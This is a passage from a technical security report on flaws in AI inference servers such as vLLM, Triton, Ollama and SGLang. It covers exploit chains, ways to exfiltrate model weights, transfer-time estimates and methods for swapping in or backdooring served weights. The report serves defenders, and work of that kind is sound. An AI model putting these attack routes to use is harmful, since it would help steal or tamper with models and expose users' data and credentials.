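OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), published in March, gives version 0.18.0 as the fix and says the two earlier patches had not touched these files. The flaw has two identifiers, CVE-2026-27893 and CVE-2026-4944, so someone counting CVE numbers could easily count it twice. *CVE-2026-4944* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes it as an incomplete fix of the earlier problems.

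Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* gives this flaw a score of 8.8. The rating differs from the 9.8 rating of TorchServe's URL flaw in only one component, because someone on the victim's side must load the malicious model.

CVE-2026-41523 has a different cause. The configuration of some text-classification models names an activation function, a small mathematical function that vLLM imports by name and applies to the model's output. vLLM was supposed to accept only names from a standard part of PyTorch, but the developers wrote this check as an `assert`, a Python statement intended for catching programming mistakes. Python removes `assert` statements when it runs in optimized mode, so an operator who started vLLM in that mode unknowingly removed the check, and vLLM would then import whatever the configuration named.

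This attack works only if the operator loads the malicious model, uses optimized mode and serves a particular type of model. Corgea's *vLLM*, a copy of the developers' advisory, classifies the result as arbitrary code execution. The code in the advisory imports the named object and calls it without arguments, so an attacker would also need something harmful that the server can import. The advisory does not explain where that would come from. NVD lists version 0.22.0 as the fix.

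The mistake was well known. The advisory compares it to a 2017 flaw in pysaml2, a Python login library, and points out that common code-checking tools warn against using `assert` for security. The developers of the web framework Django had already replaced all such checks in their code.

### Why the fixes kept falling short

vLLM's developers had to repair `trust_remote_code` in versions 0.11.1, 0.14.0 and 0.18.0. Each patch corrected the part of the program that somebody had reported and left the same mistake elsewhere. The likely reason is that vLLM has no single place that decides whether a model's code may run. It supports many families of models, often with separate loading code, and every piece of that code has to respect the setting. A developer who adds a new family can break the protection with one line.

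The import function behind CVE-2026-41523 has a similar weakness. About 20 places in vLLM call it, and it does no checking of its own. The advisory suggests replacing the `assert` with an ordinary condition, which Python keeps in every mode. This fixes one caller, but the advisory warns that any future caller that doesn't check its input would create the same kind of flaw.

The run of advisories may reflect closer scrutiny more than poor code. vLLM is popular, and researchers know what to look for once one flaw of this type is public. Even so, operators have reason to expect more advisories, because the patches did not change the design that produced these flaws.

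An operator should therefore keep `trust_remote_code` off where possible, but should not rely on that setting for protection when loading a model from an unknown source. For the flaw in which the setting is always on, Red Hat advises loading only trusted models and blocking the server's access to untrusted repositories. Following that advice would have prevented all the vLLM attacks described here, provided nobody had tampered with the trusted models.

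## How requests and side functions lead to control of Triton and vLLM

By default, Triton rejects requests to load a model, and vLLM has no network function for loading a different base model. An attacker may still be able to take over either server. Researchers have found flaws in lesser management functions, such as the one that controls Triton's log, and in the code that handles inference requests, which an operator can't switch off without ending the service.

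### Flaws in Triton's load function

NVD's *CVE-2023-31036* (2024) describes a path traversal flaw in Triton's load function. An attacker could use it only if the operator had started Triton in explicit mode, which is not the default. The possible results include code execution, information disclosure and data tampering. NVD does not identify which part of the request carried the path, but the model's file names are the most likely place, because a load request can include the model's files.

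An attacker who could call the load function probably didn't need this flaw to run code, because they could send a model containing a Python script. The flaw may have been more useful for placing files elsewhere on the server, where they could remain after Triton unloaded the model.

In CVE-2025-23316, Triton's Python backend, which runs models written in Python, inserted the model's name into an operating-system command without checking it for characters that have a special meaning in such commands. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz (2025) explain in *Breaking AI Inference Systems* that a load request with a crafted name made the server run the attacker's command. Their company, FuzzingLabs, used the flaw to take over Triton in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays researchers for breaking into widely used software.

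NVIDIA already knew about the flaw but did not release a fix until September, four months later. The flaw's score of 9.8 is based on the assumption that an attacker needs no special conditions. But Triton accepts load requests only in explicit mode, so operators who kept the default mode were probably safe from this form of the attack.

### Writing to any file through the log

Triton's log function used to let callers set the log file's location to any path. If the file already existed, Triton added its log entries to the end, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-0087* (2024). The entries could include text from incoming requests, so the caller could choose the file and control some of what went into it.

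If the file was a script, the attacker's text could run as a command the next time the script ran. In *Preauth RCE on NVIDIA Triton Server*, Lawliet and Peng suggest targeting scripts that run when a user logs in or scripts that belong to a model. In their demonstration, they made Triton write to the administrator's login script, then ran the script themselves to simulate a login. A real attacker would have had to wait for a login, which made the attack slower and less certain than loading a malicious model, but it worked without the load function.

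The server could write only where its process had permission. If it ran as root, the account with full administrator rights, it could alter almost any file on its machine or in its container. If it ran under a restricted account with a read-only model repository, it could not have altered a model's scripts. An attacker with write access to the weights could only have damaged them this way, because adding log entries to the end of a weight file doesn't produce a working replacement.

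### Unchecked positions in shared memory

Lawliet and Peng also reported CVE-2024-0088, a flaw in Triton's shared-memory functions. Each inference request that uses shared memory specifies where in the shared region Triton should read the input and write the output. Triton did not check these positions, so a request could make it write a model's output outside the region, over memory that the server was using for something else. The researchers add that the flaw could also reveal the contents of memory in some cases.

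Their demonstration crashed the server. Taking control would have been harder, because the attacker would have needed to know what was stored at the target address and get the model to output suitable values.

The demonstration also showed that Triton did not enforce the rule in NVIDIA's *Shared-Memory Extension* that clients must create a memory region before they register it. The researchers registered a region they had not created. It belonged to Triton's Python backend, and its name ended in a single digit, so an outsider could have guessed it.

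### The Wiz chain

By 2025, the names of the Python backend's regions ended in a random identifier too long to guess. But Triton still did not check who owned a region, and Wiz found an error message that revealed the name.

The Python backend is one of Triton's most widely used components. Several other backends depend on it, so a model may use it even if the operator configured the model for a different backend. It has two processes: a C++ process that handles requests from the main server, and a "stub" process that loads and runs the model's Python code. They communicate through a named region of shared memory, which holds the data they exchange and the structures that coordinate their work. No outside program should have access to this region.

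The attack starts with a very large request. The backend tries to enlarge its private shared memory region, fails and returns an error message to the user. In vulnerable versions, this message contained the region's full name.

The attacker could then register that name through Triton's public shared-memory function, because the function did not distinguish users' regions from internal ones.

The attacker then sends inference requests that make Triton read its input from the private region or write its output there. These requests follow the interface's normal rules, but they let an outsider read and change the memory that the backend's two processes share.

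Wiz describes two ways the attacker might use this access to run code. The attacker could corrupt structures that contain pointers, which tell a program where in memory to find something. A false pointer would direct the backend to memory outside the region. The attacker could also forge internal messages for the backend to process. Wiz withheld the details of both.

NVIDIA assigned three identifiers to the chain:

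- CVE-2025-23320 is the information leak caused by an oversized request. OSV's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) gives it a score of 7.5.
- CVE-2025-23319 is an out-of-bounds write, in which a request makes the backend write outside the memory meant for that data. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) gives it 8.1 and lists remote code execution as a possible result.
- CVE-2025-23334 is an out-of-bounds read, which may disclose information. Its score is 5.9 in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23334* (2025).

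An outsider without an account could have used the flaw as part of a takeover, but an operator who looked only at its score of 5.9 would have had little reason to hurry.

Wiz reported the chain to NVIDIA on May 15, 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged the report the next day and released the fix in version 25.07 on August 4, 81 days after the report.

That version may not have solved the whole problem. In September, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23329, which let an attacker corrupt memory by finding and accessing the Python backend's shared memory region. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23329* lists all versions before 25.08 as affected, including 25.07, which fixed the Wiz chain. Version 25.07 probably only stopped the error message from revealing the region's name, so an attacker who learned the name another way could still reach the region. NVIDIA mentions only denial of service as a possible result. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23329*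 (2025) scores the flaw 7.5 and repeats NVIDIA's advice to limit the logging and shared-memory functions to authorised users. Version 25.08 also fixed the model-name flaw, according to *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* from AhnLab, a South Korean security company.

NVIDIA later made a broader change by turning off shared memory for clients by default, starting with Triton version 26.04 (*Release 2.68.0 corresponding to NGC container 26.04*). NVIDIA's deployment guidance describes these functions as on in the pre-built server, which is correct only for older versions.

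### Takeovers at the Berlin contest

Wiz did not publish a demonstration of running code on Triton. Its researchers tried to take over the server at Pwn2Own Berlin on the day they reported the chain, but could not get their exploit working in the time allowed (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*). The date suggests that they used the same chain, although Wiz's account does not mention the contest.

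Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang, from the team Qrious Secure, succeeded the next day. Childs reports that they combined four flaws to take over Triton. The contest's organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, later credited the pair with at least three Triton flaws, which were probably part of that attack.

*(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a Zero Day Initiative advisory, describes one of the three, an error message that revealed sensitive information. The vulnerability database Vulners links it to CVE-2025-23320, the leak at the start of the Wiz chain. Another was CVE-2025-23318, an out-of-bounds write in code that handles internal messages, which the Zero Day Initiative scores at 8.1. According to the Zero Day Initiative, the pair also found an out-of-bounds read in a function that loads data from shared memory.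 An attacker could combine each of these with other flaws to run code as root without logging in.

The contest result is good evidence that the kind of attack Wiz described can work, because the two teams evidently found the same leak and Wiz had named forged internal messages as one route to code execution.

Seven teams attacked Triton at the contest, and five succeeded. Four of those five used flaws that NVIDIA knew about but had not yet patched, according to a table of results by Ventuzelo and Benazzouz. They write that four NVIDIA engineers assigned to audit Triton and another contest target beforehand had found more than 20 bugs. The audit evidently caught some of the same flaws that outside researchers found, but users were still running vulnerable versions when the researchers found them.

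### One mistake behind many functions

Triton's inference and management functions share some code, so one mistake can affect both. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes an example. Triton reserved memory for each HTTP request on the stack, a limited area that a program uses for temporary data, and it reserved more when the request's data was split into more pieces. A client could send a request of about 3 MB, split into so many pieces that the server ran out of stack space and crashed.

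The same pattern appeared in the code that handles inference, lists the repository, loads and unloads models, and changes trace, log and shared-memory settings. Because the inference code had it too, blocking access to the management functions would not have prevented the attack.

NVIDIA gave the problem two identifiers, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311, each with a severity score of 9.8. That score fits a complete takeover, but the engineer achieved only a crash. They built a system that tested many variations and recorded each crash. They found some signs of control over memory but no way to run code. Trail of Bits still calls code execution a realistic outcome and cites the Wiz chain in support. The comparison is weak because the Wiz chain used the shared-memory functions and did not depend on this mistake.

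At least one of the two flaws had been in Triton for more than five years. Version 25.07 fixed both by using a different area of memory and returning an error if there isn't enough.

Ventuzelo and Benazzouz found a related problem in how Triton read JSON, the text format many requests use. Malformed data sent to the server's inference, logging or repository functions could crash it.

### Path traversal flaws in 2026

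NVIDIA disclosed another path traversal flaw, CVE-2026-24147, on April 7, 2026. An attacker who uploaded a model configuration could make Triton disclose information or disrupt its service. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24147* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 4.8, based on a difficult attack and a small loss of confidential data. Such a small loss is unlikely to include a full set of weights. The flaw probably required explicit mode, because callers normally send a configuration as part of a load request, but the record does not specify the mode or which files an attacker could read. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 26.02.

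NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Release 25.09* lists a change that blocks models outside the repository, but path flaws kept appearing in other parts of the software. According to MITRE, CVE-2026-47487, a flaw in Triton's MLflow plugin, let a user read and change files outside the repository.

On August 18, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed five more flaws in Triton. Three were path traversals, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026), which lists version 26.06 as the fix for all five.

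The severity ratings for these flaws are hard to reconcile with their descriptions. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-47627* (2026) gives one path traversal a score of 9.8, which is based on severe damage to data confidentiality and integrity, but lists only denial of service as a result. Either the description is incomplete or the score is too high. MITRE's *CVE-2026-47606* lists code execution and information disclosure for another path traversal, which AhnLab rates as medium.

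In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) warned of vulnerabilities in Triton versions up to 26.06, so operators who had installed the August update had to update again, to at least 26.07. NVIDIA also disclosed two ways to bypass Triton's authentication that year, which MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) and *CVE-2026-47481* (2026) describe.

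### Attacks on vLLM through inference alone

An attacker needed only inference access to exploit two flaws in vLLM. The flaws could affect even an operator who had downloaded a trustworthy model in safetensors format and kept `trust_remote_code` off.

CVE-2025-62164 involved prompt embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a prompt inside a model. vLLM lets clients send them instead of text, as a stored PyTorch tensor (an array of numbers). vLLM loaded the tensor in a restricted PyTorch mode meant to stop stored data from running code, but that mode did not protect against every danger.

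The problem was in sparse tensors, which save space by storing only nonzero values and their positions. Since version 2.8.0, PyTorch no longer checks by default that the positions are valid. When vLLM expanded a malicious tensor to its full size, an invalid position could make it write outside the tensor's memory.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) says that this could crash the server and potentially let an attacker run code, but does not describe a successful takeover. The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.10.2 until the fix in 0.11.1. Its score is 8.8, rather than the 9.8 of other flaws here, because the rating assumes that the attacker has an ordinary user's access, which on a public service could be any customer.

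CVE-2026-22778 affected servers running a model that could process video. It combined a leak with a memory error, much as the Triton attacks did. When a client sent an invalid image, vLLM returned an error message that contained a memory address. Operating systems normally place a program's data at random addresses so that attackers can't predict where it is. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, the leak reduced the guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight.

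The memory error was in FFmpeg, third-party video software. vLLM can download a video from a URL in a user's request and pass it to OpenCV, an image-processing library that includes a copy of FFmpeg. A malicious file could make FFmpeg's decoder write more data than fits in the memory set aside for it. With the leaked memory address, an attacker could use this overflow to run commands on the server.

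OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) describes the attack in enough detail to make code execution credible and gives the flaw a score of 9.8. It affected vLLM from version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (February 2, 2026) notes that vLLM requires no credentials by default. Requiring an API key did not fully protect the server, because one of the two vulnerable functions processed requests before vLLM checked the key. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw as critical because an attacker needs neither an account nor any action by a user.

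### From control of the server to the weights

Wiz lists model theft among the possible consequences of its findings, as do Lawliet and Peng, but neither describes copying a model from a server. The contest teams demonstrated control of Triton, but this doesn't show that they could move hundreds of gigabytes out of a company's network.

An attacker who can run code needs few further steps to reach the weights, because the code has the serving process's access to them. Access to memory alone is less useful for theft. In the Wiz chain, the private memory region holds the data that the backend's two processes exchange. An attacker who could read and change this data might see other users' requests and alter the model's answers before finding a way to run code. The model's weights are not normally stored in that region, so stealing them would probably require the later steps that Wiz withheld.

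The table lists the strongest publicly reported result for each attack. The last column gives the likely effect of a filter that forwards only inference requests.

| Attack | Functions used | Strongest reported result | Would the filter stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton, CVE-2023-31036 | Load, in explicit mode | No public demonstration found | Yes |
| Triton, CVE-2024-0087 | Log settings | Wrote to a chosen file | Yes |
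| Triton, CVE-2024-0088 | Shared memory, inference | Crash | Only if no region is already registered |
| Triton, CVE-2025-23316 | Load | Ran code at the contest | Yes |
| Triton, Wiz chain | Inference, shared memory | Access to private memory | Yes, when the attacker tries to register the region |
| Triton, Qrious Secure chain | Not fully public | Took over the server at the contest | Unknown |
| Triton, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311 | Inference or management | Crash | No |
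| Triton, CVE-2026-24147 | Configuration upload | No public demonstration found | Probably |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-62164 | Inference | Crash | No |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | Inference with a video model | Ran code, according to the advisory | No |

### Where the boundary fails

This kind of filter would have stopped most of the Triton attacks in the table, but only if it blocked the log and shared-memory functions as well as the load function. The log and shared-memory functions belong with the management functions, even though neither is meant to change a model.

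Filtering requests by function would not always have stopped attacks using CVE-2024-0088, because the attacker sent the dangerous shared-memory offset in an inference request. If another program had already registered a shared-memory region and the attacker knew its name, the attacker would not have needed to call the registration function. A filter would then have had to inspect the contents of inference requests as well as their destination.

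Some connections also bypass both interfaces. When vLLM runs across several machines, the machines communicate over a randomly numbered port. A filter on the HTTP port would not protect this port, and NVIDIA advises operators to let only other vLLM machines connect to it. NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Release 26.07*, which covers vLLM because Triton can use it as a backend, warns of vulnerabilities in an older vLLM interface and in Ray, a system for distributing work across machines.

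Separating users from administrators does not protect against flaws in inference itself, because an attacker needs only the access that every user has. A company that offered video analysis through a vulnerable version of vLLM could have blocked every management function, and a customer could still have run code on the server hosting its model.

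## Copying weights out of a server

An attacker can copy weights out of an inference server by calling a function built to export models, by misusing one that sends weights between servers, or by reading the server's files or memory after breaking in. Ollama has an export function that requires no credentials. In 2026, a researcher found that strangers could trigger a function in the SGLang server meant for copying weights to new servers.

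### Ollama's push function

After its work on TorchServe, Oligo examined Ollama and reported six problems to its maintainers on May 18, 2024. Three days later, the maintainers confirmed four and disputed the other two. Oligo's *More Models, More ProbLLMs*, published on October 30, describes all six.

The four confirmed flaws have CVE numbers. None of them gives an attacker the weights.

| Flaw | Cause | Effect | First fixed version, according to Oligo |
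|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-39719 | Error messages from the create function depend on whether a file exists | Reveals which files are on the server | None as of 0.3.14 |
| CVE-2024-39720 | The create function reads past the end of a malformed GGUF file | Crashes the server | 0.1.46 |
| CVE-2024-39721 | The create function can start reading a source that never ends | Overloads the server | 0.1.34 |
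| CVE-2024-39722 | Path traversal in the push function | Reveals which files are on the server | 0.1.46 |

Oligo's summary lists all four flaws as patched in version 0.1.47, but its detailed entry for CVE-2024-39719 lists that flaw as still open in 0.3.14. The detailed entry is probably right, because it refers to a much later version.

Oligo called the two disputed problems "model theft" and "model poisoning". Model theft uses push, Ollama's upload function. An attacker can name their own registry instead of Ollama's, and Ollama then sends the whole model there without checking who made the request. Each push request names a single model, so stealing every model on a server would probably take one request per model, rather than the single request Oligo describes, but sending the extra requests is easy.

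In model poisoning, a caller instead uses Ollama's pull function to make the server download a model from an unverified source. Repeated downloads can also fill the disk until the server stops working.

The maintainers did not deny that the functions behave this way, but said operators should use a proxy or similar filter to control which functions end users can reach. Oligo called it dangerous to assume that operators would do this, because every deployment offered all the functions on one port and the documentation didn't tell operators to separate them. It asked Ollama to move management to a separate port, as it said TorchServe and Triton do. TorchServe does, but Triton has most of its management functions on the same ports as inference.

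The maintainers have a point that push works as designed, but the outcome of the dispute leaves operators worse off. The problem has no CVE number, so a vulnerability scan is unlikely to find it, and installing the latest version doesn't remove it. Oligo lists both disputed problems for versions up to 0.1.34, but that was the newest version when it did the research. Two years later, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* still described the create and push functions as lacking authentication.

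Oligo also found about 10,000 internet addresses running Ollama and judged from their version numbers that one in four was vulnerable. The share at risk of model theft was probably higher, because newer versions have the same push function. A server was at risk unless its operator had put a filter in front of it.

### Why SGLang can send weights to other machines

During reinforcement learning, the inference servers need new weights after every training step. hebiao064 points out in *Efficient RL Training* that the servers and the training program often run as separate processes built on different software, so something has to synchronise the weights between them.

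Training and inference both stop while the weights are being transferred, so developers have a strong reason to speed up the transfer. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) compares several methods for Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Transferring the weights through the disk took several minutes. Broadcasting them over the cluster's network took 53 seconds, and a method that sends each GPU only the weights it needs took 7 seconds.

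All of these methods bring weights into the inference server. SGLang's developers also added a function for sending weights out, so that new servers could start quickly. LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025) describes a scheme in which a new server copies its weights from the GPU memory of one that is already running. In *Support loading weights from remote instance* (2025), the developer amysaq2023 reported that this cut the loading time of the model DeepSeek-R1 from about 440 seconds to less than 10.

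The design came from reinforcement learning. When a reviewer asked why the transfer took two steps, amysaq2023 replied that the idea came from SGLang's existing function for receiving weights from a training program. The published review comments deal with performance, naming and tests, and nobody asks who should be allowed to request the weights.

As in SGLang, a new vLLM server on Huawei's Ascend chips can pull weights from a running one, using a plugin described in vLLM Ascend's *RFork Guide*.

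### CVE-2026-15978

On July 30, 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published six flaws in SGLang that Apoorv Dayal had reported. One of them, CVE-2026-15978, lets anyone who can reach the server copy the model if the operator has set no API keys. The attacker calls two functions that together make the server broadcast all its weights to another machine. These are almost certainly the two functions that amysaq2023 added. The attacker doesn't have to corrupt memory or run a program on the server, because SGLang treats the request like one from a legitimate new server.

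The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) lists all SGLang versions up to 0.5.15 as affected. Versions before 0.5.3 probably aren't, because SGLang's release notes show that the feature first shipped in 0.5.3, in October 2025.

The flaw has a severity score of 7.5, which reflects a severe loss of confidential data but no changes to data and no interruption of service. The score would be the same whether the server ran a free public model or one that cost millions of dollars to train.

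CERT/CC tried and failed to coordinate with SGLang's maintainers, and published its note without a patch. An earlier CERT/CC note on SGLang, from May, also contained only workarounds. The maintainers had begun replacing pickle in SGLang's code, which addresses unsafe deserialization but would not stop an unauthorised weight transfer.

It is unclear whether a fix now exists. Wiz's *CVE-2026-15978*, an entry written by AI, recommends upgrading to a patched version later than 0.5.15, but CERT/CC's note lists no such version. SGLang has since reached version 0.5.23, and its developers may have fixed the flaw. Until they confirm a fix, operators would be safer assuming the flaw remains and relying on API keys and a firewall.

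Another of the six flaws affects SGLang servers with only an administrator key configured. On these servers, the server-information function returns API keys to callers (CVE-2026-15977), so an operator who set that key to protect the weights could have exposed it.

Three of the remaining flaws allow remote code execution. They are in the function that loads LoRA adapters, the function that updates weights from disk and an optional component called the dumper. The sixth lets an attacker make the server fetch data from internal addresses or read local files instead of loading an image.

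Stealing weights through CVE-2026-15978 may be harder than the description suggests. The broadcast uses NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, which needs network connections besides the one that carries the HTTP request. A firewall that admits only HTTP and blocks outgoing connections would probably stop it. LMSYS warns that sending weights with NCCL competes with normal work on the GPUs and delays answers, so an operator might notice. A proof of concept exists, according to the CVE record. As of August 2026, Wiz knew of no confirmed attacks.

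### Files and memory after a break-in

An attacker who can run code on the server, through flaws like those in TorchServe, Triton and vLLM, doesn't need an export function to copy the weights. According to Oligo, older versions of Ollama also allowed remote code execution through CVE-2024-37032, which Wiz disclosed in June 2024.

The easiest copy of the weights to steal is usually the files the server loaded the model from. They are complete, and common software can read them. The copy in GPU memory is harder to use. According to LMSYS, SGLang splits blocks of weights across GPUs, merges some that are separate in the original files, and calculates others only after loading. A thief would have to collect every GPU's share and work out how to reverse these changes.

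Attackers have more reason to target a server's memory when its disk holds no model files. LMSYS advertises that copying DeepSeek-R1 from a running server saves about 600 GB of storage on the new machine. An attacker who broke into that machine might find no model on its disk, but the same copying feature can also send the weights elsewhere.

A flaw that only lets an attacker read files is a less reliable way to copy weights. The SGLang flaw that reads a local file in place of an image could expose passwords and other small secrets, but a function designed to load images is unlikely to return a weight file of many gigabytes.

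### Bleeding Llama

In February 2026, the security company Cyera reported a flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482, that could put part of the server's memory into a model file and send it to an attacker. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.1.

The cause was a missing check in Ollama's create function, which can convert an uploaded GGUF model to a different numerical precision. The file records how many numbers each block of weights contains. Ollama used this figure without comparing it with the amount of data present, according to GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a copy of Cyera's technical article. If the figure was too high, Ollama kept reading into adjacent memory and saved the contents as part of the new model. The attacker could then retrieve the model with push.

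The attack requires access to both functions but no credentials. Cyera counts about 300,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet and writes that Ollama accepts connections from every network by default. Red Hat, however, says default deployments accept connections only from the same machine, which matches Ollama's standard setting.

The official description of the flaw, quoted by The Hacker News, lists versions before 0.17.1 as affected. The fix compares the stated size with the real one before converting anything. Ollama shared a proposed fix with Cyera on February 25, and Borecraft, a commentator's site, says the fix was released the same day. The CVE did not appear until May 1, so for two months users had little reason to treat the update as urgent. Cyera's researcher had raised this danger with Ollama in February.

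#### Does this count as reading the weights?

Cyera tested the attack on a server where three people were chatting with Llama 3.1. The leaked memory contained users' prompts, the system prompts of other models, and environment variables. Cyera doesn't list weights among the data it recovered. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-5757*, which covers a closely related flaw, says leaked memory "may include model data" but gives no example.

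Some weights could plausibly leak, for instance if the server were converting another model at the time. They would be fragments mixed with unrelated data, and an attacker would struggle to assemble a working model from them. Bleeding Llama is therefore a serious leak of conversations and credentials, but it does not give an attacker a usable copy of the weights.

An attacker can copy the weights without using the flaw, because the attack already requires access to push, and push can send out any complete model on the server. The update to 0.17.1 stops the memory leak but leaves push without authentication, so if an operator installs it and keeps the port open, an attacker can still copy every model.

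#### What leaked credentials might open

trackr.live's *Ollama's GGUF Quantizer Bleeds Heap* notes that Cyera's demonstration recovered access keys for Amazon's cloud, along with a setting that connects the coding assistant Claude Code to Amazon's Bedrock service.

What an attacker could do with such keys depends on their permissions. An attacker whose keys only allow using models through Bedrock would be able to run up a bill, but not download those models' weights. Keys that can read a company's storage could give access to all the models it keeps there, including ones that never ran on the leaking server.

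An attacker who steals keys to the storage that holds the weights can download the weights directly from the storage provider. The inference server sends out only the small file that contained the keys, so limiting its outgoing traffic wouldn't stop the theft. Installing the patch doesn't cancel stolen keys, so Cyera advises operators of exposed servers to replace their keys.

#### The second identifier

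On April 22, 2026, CERT/CC published what looks like the same flaw under another number, CVE-2026-5757. *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes the same missing check in the same part of Ollama, and the same use of push to send the data out. CERT/CC credits Jeremy Brown, who found the flaw with the help of AI.

CERT/CC wrote that it could not reach Ollama and that no patch was available. By then, version 0.17.1 had been out for about two months. The CVE Program's *There exists an unauthenticated remote information disclosure vulnerability in Ollama's model quantization* (2026) lists only one affected version, 0.13.5, which is older than the fix.

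Brown and Cyera probably found the same bug independently, in which case version 0.17.1 fixes it. The accounts don't match exactly, because CERT/CC also mentions writing to memory, which Cyera does not describe. Borecraft notes that neither Ollama nor CERT/CC has publicly confirmed that the update covers Brown's report.

### How long a copy takes

The minimum transfer time is the size of the weights divided by the speed of the connection. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, or 1,120 gigabits. Copying it at 1 gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 GB, and copying it at the same speed takes about 2.2 hours.

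The table gives the same calculation for other speeds and for a 35 MB LoRA adapter, the size of the one in Red Hat's backdoor example.

| Connection speed | Adapter, 35 MB | 70 billion parameters, 140 GB | One trillion parameters, 1,000 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 28 seconds | 31 hours | 9.3 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 3 seconds | 3.1 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | Under 1 second | 19 minutes | 2.2 hours |
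| 10 Gbit/s | Under 1 second | 1.9 minutes | 13 minutes |

Real transfers take longer than this because the slowest component limits the speed. The server may share its internet connection with other machines, the attacker's own connection may be slower, and the disk may not deliver the files fast enough.

Transfers inside a data centre are much faster. The 53 seconds that LMSYS measured for Kimi-K2 works out to about 150 gigabits per second, and the 7-second method to more than 1,000. An ordinary internet connection can't carry data at that rate, but an intruder who already controls another machine in the cluster could copy the weights there in under a minute and send them out slowly later, even if the operator had since shut down the original server.

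Splitting a model across machines can help or hinder a thief. Two machines that each hold half of the weights can send them out in half the time if they have separate internet connections, but no faster than one machine if they share a connection. If one of the machines can't send data out, the copy may be incomplete, unless the machines load the weights from a shared disk.

An attacker who can run code on the server could also shrink the model first by storing each weight with less precision. At half a byte per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model would take up 35 GB and could be copied in less than five minutes at 1 gigabit per second. The copy would be somewhat less accurate than the original.

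At ordinary connection speeds, a thief needs hours at most to copy the weights, so an attack that begins on a Friday night could be over before anyone returns to work. Limiting outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second would stretch the copying of the trillion-parameter model to more than nine days, which gives the operator time to notice. Wiz lists large transfers to unfamiliar addresses among the signs of an attack on SGLang. Such a transfer should stand out on a server that normally sends only text.

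### What a copy is worth

Many of the models on exposed servers are free to download. Someone who copied Llama 3.1 from an exposed Ollama server, for example, would get a file that its developer, Meta, already distributes. The operator would lose some bandwidth and perhaps some privacy, since the attacker would learn which model the organisation uses.

The developer of a closed model earns money from it and controls who can use it, and loses both advantages once someone else has the weights. The developer has no way to recall stolen weights, and the thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring, remove its safeguards with further training, and pass copies on.

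The timing of a theft can also matter. SGLang's developers write that their software for distributing requests was used in training GLM-4.5 and later models. Developers often publish such models eventually, and a stolen copy then has little value. A thief who reached the training cluster could get the model before its developer had finished testing it or decided whether to release it.

A private fine-tune is a public model that an organisation has trained further on its own data. A thief can get the original for free, so the loss is whatever the organisation added. That may include months of work, specialised knowledge and even confidential text, because models can memorise parts of their training data. Oligo says many Ollama users run private models.

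If the organisation fine-tuned its model with a LoRA adapter, the thief needs only the adapter and a free copy of the base model. A traffic limit strict enough to make copying a 140 GB model take more than a day would delay a 35 MB adapter by only 28 seconds.

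## Replacing or backdooring the weights a server runs

An attacker who can change the weights on an inference server can change what its users receive without copying anything out. The attacker might serve another model under a name users already request, switch the server to a different default version, add a LoRA adapter, or overwrite weights while the model runs. RAND's *Model Manipulation* traces such access to insiders, stolen credentials, misconfigured systems and compromised suppliers.

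### Four ways to change a model

| Change | Access needed | After a restart | What an operator might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model under the same name | Write access to the stored files, or a function that loads or creates models | Remains if the stored files changed | Different style, speed or memory use; a changed file hash |
| New default version | TorchServe's management interface, or write access to Triton's repository | Remains in Triton; may not in TorchServe | A different version number |
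| Added adapter | vLLM's adapter function, or write access to an adapter that the operator loads at launch | Disappears, unless the operator loads it at launch | A new name in the model list, or a changed file hash |
| New numbers in the running model | A weight-update function, or control of the serving process | Disappears if the stored files are clean | A pause or some dropped requests, but no changed file |

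Someone who can write to the stored weight files can replace the weights without a software flaw or a management function. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point about models on ordinary computers, where file access is enough to swap in a backdoored build of the same model. Management functions give similar power to people who can't write to the files. In Ollama, for example, the create and pull functions can put a different model under an existing name.

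Changing the default version in TorchServe can only bring back an older model, perhaps one the operator withdrew because of its faults. In Triton, an attacker with write access to the repository can add their own version, which effectively replaces the model for everyone who doesn't request a specific version.

vLLM serves each adapter under its own name. When Red Hat loaded a malicious adapter into a running server, the adapter appeared in the model list next to the base model, which was still available under its old name. Such an adapter therefore affects other users only if their software requests it or the attacker gives it the name of an adapter they already use. Red Hat's statement that an attacker who reaches the adapter function "gains full control" omits this condition.

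A change to the weights of a running model is the hardest to detect, because the model's name, stored files and entry in the model list all stay the same.

### How vLLM updates a running model

Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of new weights, and each training framework used to have its own code for getting them into vLLM. Hao, Hegde and colleagues, in *Native RL APIs in vLLM*, describe the standard functions that replaced this duplicated work. An update has four phases:

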